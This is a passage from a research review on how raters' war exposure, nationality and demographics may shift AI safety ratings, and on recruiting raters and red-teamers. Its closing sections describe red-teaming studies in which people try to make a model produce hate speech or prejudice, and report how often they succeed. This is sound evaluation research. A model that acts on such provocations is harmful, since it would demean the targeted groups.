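The disagreement over general outlook comes partly from how studies define exposure. Many of the terrorism studies asked people how worried or angry they were about terrorism and then asked for their political views. People who already favour tough policing may well worry more about terrorists, so a correlation between worry and political views doesn't show that attacks changed anyone's mind. When researchers compared people before and after a specific attack, or showed them news of one, the correlation fell to 0.072 for conservative views and to 0.044 for hostility to other groups, and the second figure was not significant. Timing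 could matter too, since many of the terrorism studies measured opinions straight after the exposure, while the typical war study did so a decade later.

The size of the effect also depended on the country. The correlation with hostility was about 0.16 in the United States and Israel and 0.08 elsewhere. Terrorism increased attachment to the nation and its leaders mainly in the United States (0.155), hardly at all in Israel (0.004), and slightly elsewhere (0.053). Much of the American figure seems to reflect support for President Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only seven of the studies took place outside the West and Israel, so the results offer little guidance about raters in, say, Kenya or India.

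Hostility was strongest towards people the public linked with the attackers. It averaged 0.153 when the link was close, as with Muslims after an Islamist attack, and 0.087 when there was no link. This fits the pattern for war, except that the hostility spread from the perpetrators to a whole religion. A rater who has lived through an attack might treat a question about Muslims in general as if it were about a particular enemy.

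Reported effects of Islamist attacks on Western publics got smaller after 2001. Some commentators have suggested that people became numb to the attacks, but the decline seems to be mostly because so many of the early studies were American and dealt with 11 September. In Britain, support for tougher security policies rose among users of a voting-advice website after the London Bridge attack of 2017, and by a broadly similar amount after another attack there in 2019. Both attacks fell during election campaigns, and the shifts were still visible on polling day, 5 and 13 days later. Ratings collected in the fortnight after a major attack may therefore reflect the mood at the time as well as the raters' settled views. Recording the date of each rating takes almost no effort and would let designers check for this.

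### When exposure divides people

An average effect near zero can mean that nobody changed, or that people changed in opposite directions and the effects cancelled out. Barceló warns that such cancelling may explain some of the null results. Ruhrman, Pliskin and colleagues (2024) found what looks like an example among Jewish Israelis in *Is Exposure to Conflict-Related Violence Associated With Less Intergroup Empathy?*

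In the first study, 223 people reported whether they had experienced any of five effects of the conflict: losing someone close, being hurt, having someone close to them hurt, witnessing violence, or losing money. A week later they read about a Palestinian couple struggling with illness or debt, and rated how much empathy they felt. Exposure made no difference overall. But on a six-point scale, each additional kind of exposure was associated with 0.20 points less empathy among right-wing participants and 0.19 points more among left-wing ones.

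In the second study, 44 participants had lost a close relative to the conflict and 52 had not. All watched a Palestinian man describe how Israeli soldiers had shot dead his 14-year-old brother. Among right-wing participants, the bereaved felt less empathy for him than the others, by 2.36 points on a six-point scale. Bereavement made no clear difference among left-wing participants, possibly because those who had not lost a relative already scored about 5 out of 6.

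In the third study, 520 Israelis answered questions about a Ukrainian refugee family during the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The effects were in the same directions but were not statistically significant. This is some evidence that exposure to war matters less when respondents are asked about people affected by a war that is not their own.

Across the three studies, Ruhrman and colleagues put the effect of exposure on empathy at −0.22 for the right and +0.12 for the left. The figure for the right depends heavily on the study of bereavement, which had only 96 participants. Without that study, the average effect for the right, weighted by sample size, is about −0.11. The researchers recruited bereaved people through NGOs and social networks, so the sample may not be typical of the bereaved. They also measured ideology after the violence. If losing a relative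 pushes some people to the right, the bereaved right will include former centrists, and comparing them with lifelong right-wingers does not isolate the effect of the loss.

Even so, the finding is a reason for designers to be cautious about hiring a few war survivors to supply "the survivor's view". Survivors may disagree with each other more than people who were never near the violence, and a small group could lean either way depending on their politics. Averaging their ratings could also hide the disagreement.

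### Why a gap between nations does not reveal its cause

Nationality is a convenient stand-in for a rater's exposure to war because it is much easier to record. Views on force do differ between countries. In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran a survey experiment with American, British, French and Israeli citizens on the use of nuclear weapons and the killing of civilians. The Israelis were the most hawkish, the Americans and French were roughly level, and the British were consistently the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians.

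The four publics nevertheless reasoned in much the same way. In each country, a majority or close to it would support using nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. Absolute prohibitions had little influence on opinion in any of the countries. Differences between individuals were more closely related to how much they valued their compatriots' lives over foreigners' and how strongly they believed in retribution.

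The Israeli result may reflect the experience of living with war, but Israel also differs from the other three countries in having conscription, an unresolved conflict with its neighbours and its own news media. A survey of four countries cannot separate these influences. Exposure to war also does not explain why the French were more hawkish than the British, who have had the more recent armed conflict at home, in Northern Ireland. Neither alliances nor treaties explain this difference. Both countries belong to NATO, and both have joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the ban on attacking civilians in detail. The United States and Israel have not joined it, so if treaties determined public opinion, the French should have resembled the British more than the Americans.

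How a public interprets violence depends partly on who gets to explain it. Researchers usually expect people to turn against whoever attacked them, but Villamil, in *How political actors influence war legacies*, describes a case where fear and broken social networks kept people from coping with a conflict together and forming memories of it, which left them more vulnerable to state propaganda. Two countries that suffered equally could form different views if only one had a free press.

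A rater's nationality may not show who the enemy was. Many of the wars in Barceló's collection were civil wars, in which the enemy was another group in the same country. In Sierra Leone both the rebels and the army were multi-ethnic, so a designer could not infer from a rater's nationality or ethnicity which side the rater's family had feared. Surveys can also misrepresent a nation by leaving people out. Of the 326 studies of terrorism, 135 examined only a majority group, such as Israeli Jews, and 15 examined only minorities.

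Even within one country, poll results can also differ depending on the options offered. In 2015, 45% of Americans said that dropping the atomic bombs on Japan had been the right thing to do, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that in a 2015 poll that offered several courses of action, only 28.5% chose dropping both bombs, while 31.6% would have demonstrated the weapon first.

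*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* describes a 2015 survey about a hypothetical war with Iran, in which Americans chose between a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. Just over 59% said they would back a president who ordered the nuclear attack. When the researchers also offered a diplomatic settlement, 41.1% chose it and 40.3% still preferred the attack. Similarly, if a rater compares two answers about Iran that both assume the war must go on, her choice will not show whether she would rather have negotiated. Designers who compare raters in two countries therefore need to show both groups the same pairs of answers, in closely matching translations.

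Asking raters about their exposure to violence as well as their nationality would help to separate the effects of the two. A designer could then compare people from the same country who have and have not lived through violence. Both groups have the same laws, alliances and, to some extent, news, so a difference between their views could still be due to selection, but not to the national traits they share.

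### The likely pattern in ratings

On the strike prompt, the country where a designer hires raters will probably matter far more than whether those raters have been exposed to war. Barceló's studies mostly compare people on the same side of a war, so the split of 53% to 47% describes raters who share an enemy and leaves out the difference between the two sides, which could be much larger. Suppose 80% of raters in one warring country prefer the answer that defends the strike, and only 20% in the other do. The gap between the countries would be 60 points, while an exposure effect of the size Barceló found would separate exposed from unexposed raters within either country by about four points.

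Exposure to war would probably matter less if the same prompt named a war on another continent, though the only direct evidence is the inconclusive study of Israelis and Ukrainian refugees. Raters could still be loyal to one side because of alliances or shared religion. A designer who wants raters with experience of war but no stake in the conflict might look for survivors of a different war, but should still ask which side they sympathise with.

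Exposure should make little or no difference, on average, to ratings on the torture prompt. This prediction is less secure because it rests on survey items about defence and policing, and none of the pooled outcomes measured views on torture. Ratings could also shift temporarily after an attack, or survivors on the left and right could move apart without changing the average. None of this research tested whether people who have lived through a war know the laws of war better, so it gives no reason to expect a gap in either direction on the hospital prompt.

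Nationality may affect views on force in general even where exposure to war does not. Given a prompt about bombing a city to shorten a war, British raters would probably choose the permissive answer less often than Israeli raters. Raters from both countries would probably choose it less often if the bombing would kill more civilians.

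## What studies of AI safety raters have found about background

Most studies of raters' backgrounds record sex, age, ethnicity, politics or country. Researchers have compared how raters who differ in these traits judge toxic comments, unsafe images and everyday advice, but they have rarely asked raters about war. As of December 2026, searches of the research archive arXiv had found no study that recorded raters' military service or exposure to conflict and tested its effect on preference data. The searches did not cover medical and psychology journals, so such a study could exist elsewhere. Designers therefore have to extrapolate from studies of other traits to judge whether the differences found in attitude surveys also appear in ratings.

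### Raters who were close to a war

The closest thing to a study of veterans as raters comes from Ukraine. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) tested whether language models favour stereotypes about veterans and about people displaced within their own country. Fifty Ukrainian speakers checked the test items, and 34 of them then answered an anonymous survey. Ten reported that they or someone close to them was a veteran or had been displaced. The survey did not separate raters' own experience from that of people close to them, and ten people would be too few for a reliable comparison.

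Makovska and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey in which 86% of Ukrainians expected veterans to face psychological instability, compared with 50.5% of veterans. That gap is much larger than the five or six points that separated American veterans from others on defensive force. Veterans may differ most from other raters on prompts about veterans.

Other projects have used raters with some connection to a war, but mostly on one side of it, which makes the effect of their shared loyalty hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement. For *When a Language Question Is at Stake* (2023), 15 volunteers familiar with the war in Ukraine labelled offensive tweets. The researchers recorded where each volunteer was living to guard against bias, but expected Ukrainians at home and abroad to see the war's atrocities in much the same way. For *ViClaim* (2025), a data set for finding factual claims in videos,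 raters reported their own views on the war. Most were young German speakers who sided with Ukraine.

In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024), 17 teams labelled bias and propaganda in news posts from the early days of the war in Gaza. The teams wrote their own guidelines and competed partly on the quality of those guidelines, so two teams' labels could differ because of their guidelines as easily as because of their sympathies.

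Some raters believe that war has affected their judgement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026) worked with Sudanese researchers and activists who labelled hate speech in posts about the war in their own country, sometimes just after an atrocity. Interviewed afterwards, participants said that trauma and ideology inevitably shape judgement, and that nobody so close to the events could be unbiased. However, Cheboi and colleagues interviewed only four people in the Sudanese team and did not measure the effect. The raters also discussed the posts they disagreed about most and then settled on a shared label, which would have hidden some of the effect.

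The best evidence that living near violence changes how people label text comes from a study of tweets related to American gangs. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) describes this 2019 study by Patton and colleagues, in which people from the communities discussed in the tweets relied more on their own experience than graduate students did, and labelled the tweets differently. Local knowledge may explain the difference, since someone from the neighbourhood might recognise a song lyric that a student would take for a threat. The two groups presumably also differed in education and age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure to violence.

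### DIVE and its 250 violent images

The most thorough study of raters' demographics is about images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. They called the resulting dataset DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation). Of the pairs, 250 concerned violence, 300 sexually explicit content and 450 bias.

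The raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. This balance lets researchers separate the effect of age from that of gender, which they couldn't do if most of the young raters were women. Each person judged about 50 pairs, and raters from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each pair.

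The images in DIVE came from a public contest to get unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Five policy raters had already judged each image, and Rastogi and colleagues favoured prompt-image pairs on which the raters disagreed, so DIVE contains more disagreement than an ordinary sample would. The label "violent" is also broad, covering prompts about police brutality, children in a car and people caught in a tornado. Few prompts seem to raise a contested security question, and terms about politics appeared only 12 times in the 1,000 prompts.

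Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image, and then how harmful other people would find it. Overall inter-rater reliability was 0.24. The researchers measured group differences as the probability that a rating from one group would be higher than a rating from another, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
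| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 higher than 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but with about 32,000 ratings even a trivial difference can be, and the age gap in the table is negligible. On the personal question, the average score was 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men, and 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters. The gaps shrank when raters estimated other people's reactions. Asking raters whether *most people* would object to an answer about war might therefore hide differences that would appear if they gave their own view.

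Small differences like these can still change a verdict when a company relies on three to five raters per item, as many do. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else. They counted an image as flagged unsafe by a side if that side's average rating exceeded a threshold. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted the images that one side flagged and the other did not in at least half of the draws.

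In each of the three categories, women flagged between 9 and 14 images that men passed. For violence, that was about 4% to 6% of the images. Women also flagged most of the images that men flagged. South Asian and Black raters each flagged some violent images that other raters passed, but age made little difference. The gaps between ethnic groups were clearest for bias, where South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that other raters passed.

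In an earlier analysis of the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), ordinary raters and policy raters disagreed most about bias. On violence, ordinary raters gave a score of zero to many images that policy raters had called unsafe. The policy raters' training or different life experience might explain this, but the researchers had no demographic information about them and could not tell.

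Raters' comments give some idea of why they gave the scores they did. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read 5,372 comments for *Just a strange pic* and found that raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion. Nearly half of the 233 mentions of fear were about violent images. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight raters marked the resulting image as violent and four as not harmful, and several said that people might mistake the paint for blood. A former combat medic might find such a picture more upsetting than other people do, or barely notice it. DIVE cannot show which is true, because it uses demographics "as a stand-in for lived experiences" and its raters were not asked about the experiences themselves.

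### Whether members of a group agree with each other

A group can give higher scores than outsiders on average and still be full of internal disagreement. To find out how cohesive each group was, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and outsiders

The index divides a group's agreement among its own members by its agreement with outsiders, with both figures corrected for chance. An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and below 1 means the reverse. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) examines ratings of offensive comments on American news channels' YouTube videos. Republican women had an agreement of 0.170 among themselves and 0.118 with everyone else, for an index of about 1.4.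 Republican men had an agreement of 0.108 among themselves and 0.150 with everyone else, for an index of about 0.7.

In DIVE, groups defined by a single trait had indices between 0.97, for raters aged 44 and over, and 1.12, for Black raters. Combining traits produced larger values, up to 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Even an index of 1.39 can reflect low agreement within a group, because the index is the ratio of that agreement to the group's agreement with outsiders. If these young Black raters agreed with outsiders at about the overall level of 0.24, they would have agreed with each other at only about 0.33. Ali and colleagues found similarly low agreement within every group they studied.

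The index also varies with the material. Pandita and colleagues calculated it again for 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, rated by different people. It fell from 1.15 to 0.64 for Democratic men and rose from 1.10 to 1.51 for independent men. Veterans who agree with each other about checkpoints may therefore not agree about torture.

Two of the Israeli studies suggest how teams of people with experience of war might score on the index. Grossman and colleagues found that combat narrowed the range of soldiers' opinions, so a team of ex-combatants might score above 1. Ruhrman and colleagues found that exposure to violence was associated with less empathy on the right and, if anything, more on the left, so a team of survivors from both camps might score below 1. A high score could also mean that the members had all learned the same wrong version of the hospital rule.

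Asking civilians to predict how veterans would rate an answer would be cheaper than recruiting veterans. Pandita and colleagues tried something similar with political parties, asking raters to predict what Republicans would find offensive. Chance-corrected agreement between the majority prediction and Republicans' own majority verdict was 0.35 for independents and 0.25 for Democrats, too low for either group to replace Republican raters.

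One comment in that study mentioned a foreign adversary, urging someone to send Donald Trump and his sons to Iran. It was called offensive by 83% of both Democrats and Republicans, and by 91% of women but only 75% of men. A single comment with few raters proves little, but party loyalty did not determine the ratings here, even though the target was a party's leader.

### Differences between countries

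The evidence on attitudes suggests that a rater's country could matter a great deal on the strike prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this with a prompt about a real air strike, but judgements of offensive language do vary by country. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to judge such language. They found substantial differences between regions and traced them partly to individuals' moral concerns about care and purity. Those concerns could therefore also lead people from the same country to disagree.

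Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, studied six places in Asia: Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams wrote questions that become sensitive only when paired with a picture. For example, "Should I gift this?" is harmless until the picture shows a clock, which is a taboo gift in Chinese-speaking cultures. Three local raters then judged a sample of model answers, deciding whether each was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate.

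Reliability was at least 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. These figures do not measure how much raters in different countries disagree, because raters judged only the items written for their own country. In the Korean results, reliability was above 0.9 for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean prompts. Hired raters judged the English prompts and members of the research team judged the Korean ones, so either the language or the choice of raters could explain the gap. A comparison of Israeli raters working in Hebrew with British raters working in English would have the same problem.

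*Pluralis* contains little about the use of force. Parrish and colleagues chose to focus on hazards that depend on culture, such as hate speech, and moved away from threats that most countries recognise, such as making weapons. Its closest category to security is "inter-communal and historical tensions", which produced some of the highest rates of culturally inappropriate answers from the models, according to the project's automated judges. Parrish and colleagues also describe Multi3Hate, a 2025 collection of memes with raters from five countries, whose judgements of hate speech differed substantially.

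Even a large difference between countries may never show up in preference data, because raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. They concluded that the answers usually generated for raters to compare are too similar to reveal what people disagree about, so they generated deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

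### Stable choices across groups

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much smaller differences between groups. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies, and had ten people choose the better course of action in each. In every dilemma, one option expressed a trait such as empathy and the other went against it. This table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the trait:

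| Trait | England | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49 | 49 | 46 |
| Emotion regulation | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Empathy | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Impulsiveness | 43 | 41 | 43 |

Men and women differed by no more than two points on any trait. The largest gap between age groups was six points, on empathy, where raters under 35 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54. The study included 550 raters and more than 23,000 choices, so it is good evidence that demographic differences do not show up everywhere.

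These results are weaker evidence about war, because none of the four traits concerns force and most of the raters came from two allied countries. The percentages also average over hundreds of dilemmas, so differences could cancel out. If English raters were more assertive than Americans at work and less assertive at home, the two groups could still have the same total. American surveys found a gap of about six points between veterans and others on defensive force, and a gap of that size looks like stability in this table.

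Taubenfeld and colleagues also found support for Zhang and colleagues' concern about uniform answers. On dilemmas that split people about evenly, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time when asked repeatedly, so a rater comparing two answers from one model would usually have no real choice between positions.

### Experience and attitudes as better guides

Demographic traits might predict little because they are poor proxies for a person's experiences. The best-known test of a specific experience concerns online harassment. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate comments for toxicity. Those who had personally been harassed were more likely than others to flag a randomly chosen comment. This resembles the question about war survivors, and selection is a problem here too, because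 people who are quick to see hostility may both report more harassment and flag more comments.

Raters' attitudes also matter. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, gave raters psychological questionnaires. Those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, which involves deference to authority and tradition, were more likely to label a text sexist. Those who scored higher on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, were less likely to. A designer who recorded only whether raters were conservative could miss both effects, because they might cancel out. Barceló found that exposure to war had no significant effect on authoritarian attitudes, so a war survivor's past probably wouldn't influence her ratings through authoritarianism.

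Age sometimes serves as a rough measure of experience. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reported that older and younger people judged content advocating violence differently, and attributed this to what older people had known or lived through. But the analysis tested whether the two groups answered a set of questions in the same pattern. It did not establish which group was more tolerant of violence or measure the experiences offered as the explanation.

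Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested the effect of recruiting people for their experience. They had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. Those with experience found the posts more relevant to them (3.38 against 2.97 on a five-point scale), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61).

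Harm ratings did change when raters had a conversation beforehand. Some raters read a short story about a public dispute and then discussed their own connection to the subject with a language model, which turned their replies into a first-person account they could consult as they worked. Their average harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for raters who skipped this step. The effect was larger among people the researchers had not recruited for their experience. These people often turned out to have relevant experience of another kind.

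Munir and colleagues conclude that a person's background influences ratings mainly when something brings it to mind. If so, a veteran who rates a hundred answers in a hurry may judge them much as anyone else would until she is asked about her service. Another explanation is that raters picked up hints from the conversation about what the researchers wanted and went along with them. Munir and colleagues argue against this because raters who had the conversation disagreed with each other more, whereas a hint should have pushed them all the same way. That is reasonable, though people can interpret the same hint differently.

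The finding that recruitment made no difference is less certain. With 52 people in each group, the study would probably have missed a gap much smaller than half a standard deviation, and the gaps in DIVE were smaller than that. The researchers chose posts on which background seemed most likely to matter, so an ordinary set of posts would probably show an even smaller difference.

### How group differences compare with individual ones

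A rater's past ratings predict their future ratings far better than demographics do. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict how individual people would judge a text. Munir and colleagues report that a person's earlier judgements were a much better basis for prediction than demographics. When Rastogi and colleagues told a language model which demographic group to imitate, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.23 with that group's scores.

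This makes sense, given how small the group differences are. If ratings follow a bell curve, the probabilities in DIVE can be turned into gaps in standard deviations, the unit that Barceló and Grossman and colleagues used. For two groups of equal size, a gap of d standard deviations accounts for this share of all the variation:

share = d² / (d² + 4)

| Groups compared | What people judged | Gap (standard deviations) | Chance that a random member of one group scores higher | Share of variation |
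|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli combat soldiers of the Second Intifada and non-combatants | Reconciliation | 0.30 | 58% | 2.2% |
| Black and White raters in DIVE | Harm in images | 0.25 | 57% | 1.5% |
| Women and men in DIVE | Harm in images | 0.18 | 55% | 0.8% |
| People exposed and not exposed to wartime violence | Antagonism towards the enemy | 0.14 | 54% | 0.5% |

These figures are rough. DIVE's scores cluster at zero instead of forming a bell curve, and the rows on war come from surveys of attitudes, which may carry over only partly to ratings. The estimate for combat also narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the effects of war are about as large as the demographic differences that researchers have detected among raters. A study as large as DIVE could probably detect them too if it asked about the right experiences and used the right questions.

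In every row, at least 97% of the variation is within the groups. Some of it comes from lasting disagreement between individuals, and some from carelessness or differences between the items people judged. A designer who wants to predict how a particular veteran will rate an answer would do better to start with her previous ratings than with her service record.

Group differences matter more for predicting what a model will learn, because individual quirks tend to average out over thousands of ratings while differences shared by a whole group do not. Suppose raters overall split evenly between a cautious and a permissive answer, but two halves of the team differ by 0.25 standard deviations, as Black and White raters did in DIVE. About 55% of one half would choose the cautious answer, compared with 45% of the other. With β at 10, a model that initially gave each answer equally often would give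 the cautious one 88% of the time after training on the first half's ratings, and 12% of the time after training on the second half's.

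## Choosing raters and red-teamers

Small differences between groups of raters can reverse a model's usual answer if almost all the raters come from one group. A designer therefore needs to know who her raters are. Many designers don't know, because an outside firm hires the raters.

### Who does the work now

Two projects show how much the workforce can vary. A vendor supplied the annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers. Most were from India (56%) or Nigeria (24%), and the rest were from Brazil (8%), Pakistan (8%) and Ethiopia (4%). Sixty-one people compared responses to moral dilemmas for *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), earning an average of $9.25 an hour. All had degrees, and 34% were British, 25% American and 13% Canadian.

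These two pools could easily disagree about the strike prompt, since the raters follow different news and their countries belong to different alliances. But a list of raters' countries is little help in judging their exposure to conflict. Nigeria, Pakistan and Ethiopia have had serious fighting in recent years, but mostly in particular regions. The *OSWorld-Pro* vendor looked for people with degrees, who may be more likely to live in safer cities.

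Most of this work passes through intermediaries. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that technology companies in richer countries outsource it to poorer ones, where most workers find tasks on platforms such as Appen and Microworkers. Content moderation, the related job of removing harmful posts from websites, also happens mostly outside the United States, according to *I've Seen Enough* (2025).

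Anthropic used to publish more about its raters than it does now. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the raters for its 2022 assistant all lived in the United States, that 68% were White, and that more than 70% had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that data work platforms hire and manage the workers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, but this describes its early work. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that most or all developers remained opaque about data labour. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the next edition of the index. No major laboratory appears to publish how many of its raters have served in an army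 or lived through a war.

A designer who wants raters from a war zone may have to find them through local organisations. Cheboi and colleagues found their Sudanese raters in research institutes and activist networks. The group included a human rights investigator, election consultants and young peace activists. People who choose that kind of work may be less hostile to the other side than most people who have lived through the war.

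### Matching raters to the question

The hospital prompt has a correct answer, so it should go to people who know the law of war. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming project at Google, similarly sent medical conversations to medical professionals and claims about public affairs to fact-checkers. Military experience is a poor substitute for legal training. Some naval officers in Hanson and Knuppe's survey were sure a deployment was illegal when it was not.

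A short test can show which raters have the relevant knowledge. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) mixed 50 posts with known answers into 448 real ones and dropped any rater who got fewer than 80% of the known ones right. This works well for questions of fact, but on the torture prompt it would only remove raters who disagree with the test's designer.

Specialists have loyalties too. For *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), lawyers and law students from Birzeit University in the West Bank labelled bias and propaganda in posts about the war in Gaza. They had extensive training and checked translations in both Arabic and English. Legal training would help them say what the law requires of an army, but would less obviously help them recognise propaganda for their own side.

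A sample of the population should rate answers to the torture prompt, because specialists have no more authority than anyone else over what a model should value. The designer still has to decide which population to sample, and the public of the country where she sells the model is only one option. Graduates dominate both of the 2026 pools described above, which is enough to make them unsuitable for any country. A sample should match the population on education, age and region as well as sex.

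Veterans make up about 7% of American adults, so a representative sample of 200 raters would include about 14 veterans, and even fewer combat veterans. That is far too few to compare veterans with everyone else. A designer who wants both to represent the public and to make that comparison can hire extra veterans and give their ratings less weight in the training data.

The strike prompt needs raters from every side of the conflict, and existing data sets on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict often lack them. For *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), a single annotator sorted 736 messages into pro-Palestine, pro-Israel or neutral. If that person tended to read factual reports of one side's losses as partisan, nobody could have noticed. *Who Should Set the Standards?* had ten judgements of each post, but all came from Arab users, because the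 posts were in Arabic.

That study did have a feature worth copying. Ten people judged each post against Facebook's written rules, and the study also collected ten personal opinions on whether Facebook should remove it. If raters on one side think a post breaks no rule but want it removed anyway, the designer can see that the disagreement is about the rule itself.

*Mapping Violence* (2024), a collection of Bangla comments on sectarian violence, comes closer to what the strike prompt needs. Its eight raters were social scientists from different religious backgrounds, and the researchers deliberately included members of communities that had suffered such violence. Eight people cannot represent several communities, but with this mix the disagreements could at least appear.

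A rater's nationality may not reveal which side they are on, so the designer should recruit by allegiance and include some people with no tie to either side. Comparing each side's ratings with those of the outsiders would help show whether one side or both differ greatly from them.

### Giving more weight to people who bear the violence

Weidinger and colleagues argue that people who are the targets of hateful speech should have priority in judging it, since they know it best and it affects them most. They also measured how much difference this makes. Raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For discriminatory stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which could easily be chance. (The paper's text gives a much wider gap for the two rules combined, 45% against 30%, but its results table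 has 39% instead of 30%.)

*ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse from Africa and the Levant, applies the same reasoning. The abuse overwhelmingly targets women and girls, so the researchers hired only women, accepting that this leaves out some perspectives.

A similar argument supports listening especially to people who have lived under bombardment. Unlike a rater on another continent, they will suffer if a widely used model makes air strikes sound acceptable. They may also notice problems that other raters miss. In *STAR*, members of the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to stereotypes that sounded like compliments. Someone who has fled a city might similarly hear a threat in a phrase like "clearing the district".

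Hate speech usually has one target, but a strike may kill people in one town and, if it works, protect people in another. People in both towns suffer from the violence, so a designer who gives extra weight to raters from only one of them has taken a side in the war. Survivors on the same side also differ, as bereaved Israelis on the left and right did in their empathy for a Palestinian. Soldiers are even harder to place because they both suffer and inflict violence.

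In *STAR*, outsiders seemed more likely than members of the targeted group to object when a user said something hateful and the model did not challenge it. Each group caught things the other tended to miss, so flagging more answers does not make a group more accurate.

Giving some raters' judgments extra weight is easiest to defend when they are rating how an answer treats people like them. Displaced people, for example, are well placed to judge whether an answer about displaced people is demeaning, but they have no comparable authority on whether a recent military strike was justified.

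### Choosing red-teamers

Choosing red-teamers needs separate thought because gaps in their experience don't show up in the ratings. Companies and researchers already use specialists for this work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists more studies that recruited subject experts than studies that recruited crowdworkers. Red-teamers can also have little experience of red-teaming itself. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, more than half of whom had done it for less than a year. One of the 17 was a specialist in risk and crisis management.

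*STAR* directly tested whether red-teamers should share the background of the people a model might harm. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model, and 286 people rated them. Many people did both jobs, but never on the same conversation. Each red-teamer received instructions on which rule to make the model break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded.

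So background affected how people rated hate speech, but not how well they could provoke it. Applied to war, this suggests that a civilian told to ask about checkpoints might do as well as a former soldier. It doesn't show whether the civilian would have thought of checkpoints unprompted, because Weidinger and colleagues assigned the targets. That removed the main way a red-teamer's past could matter.

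*STAR* compares its conversations with those from two earlier projects with looser instructions and from ordinary users, sorting them all into 20 topics. The comparison shows that the topics red-teamers cover can depend heavily on what they are assigned. The red-teamers in Ganguli and colleagues' project, who mostly chose their own subjects, concentrated on help with malicious acts, crime and explicit stories. War does not appear in any of the 20 topic labels, although the "politically sensitive" topic may include some questions about it.

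*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied red-teamers who could draw on their own lives. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. In 45-minute sessions, they made 82 attempts to get a chatbot to express prejudice against such graduates. They judged that 52 attempts succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed.

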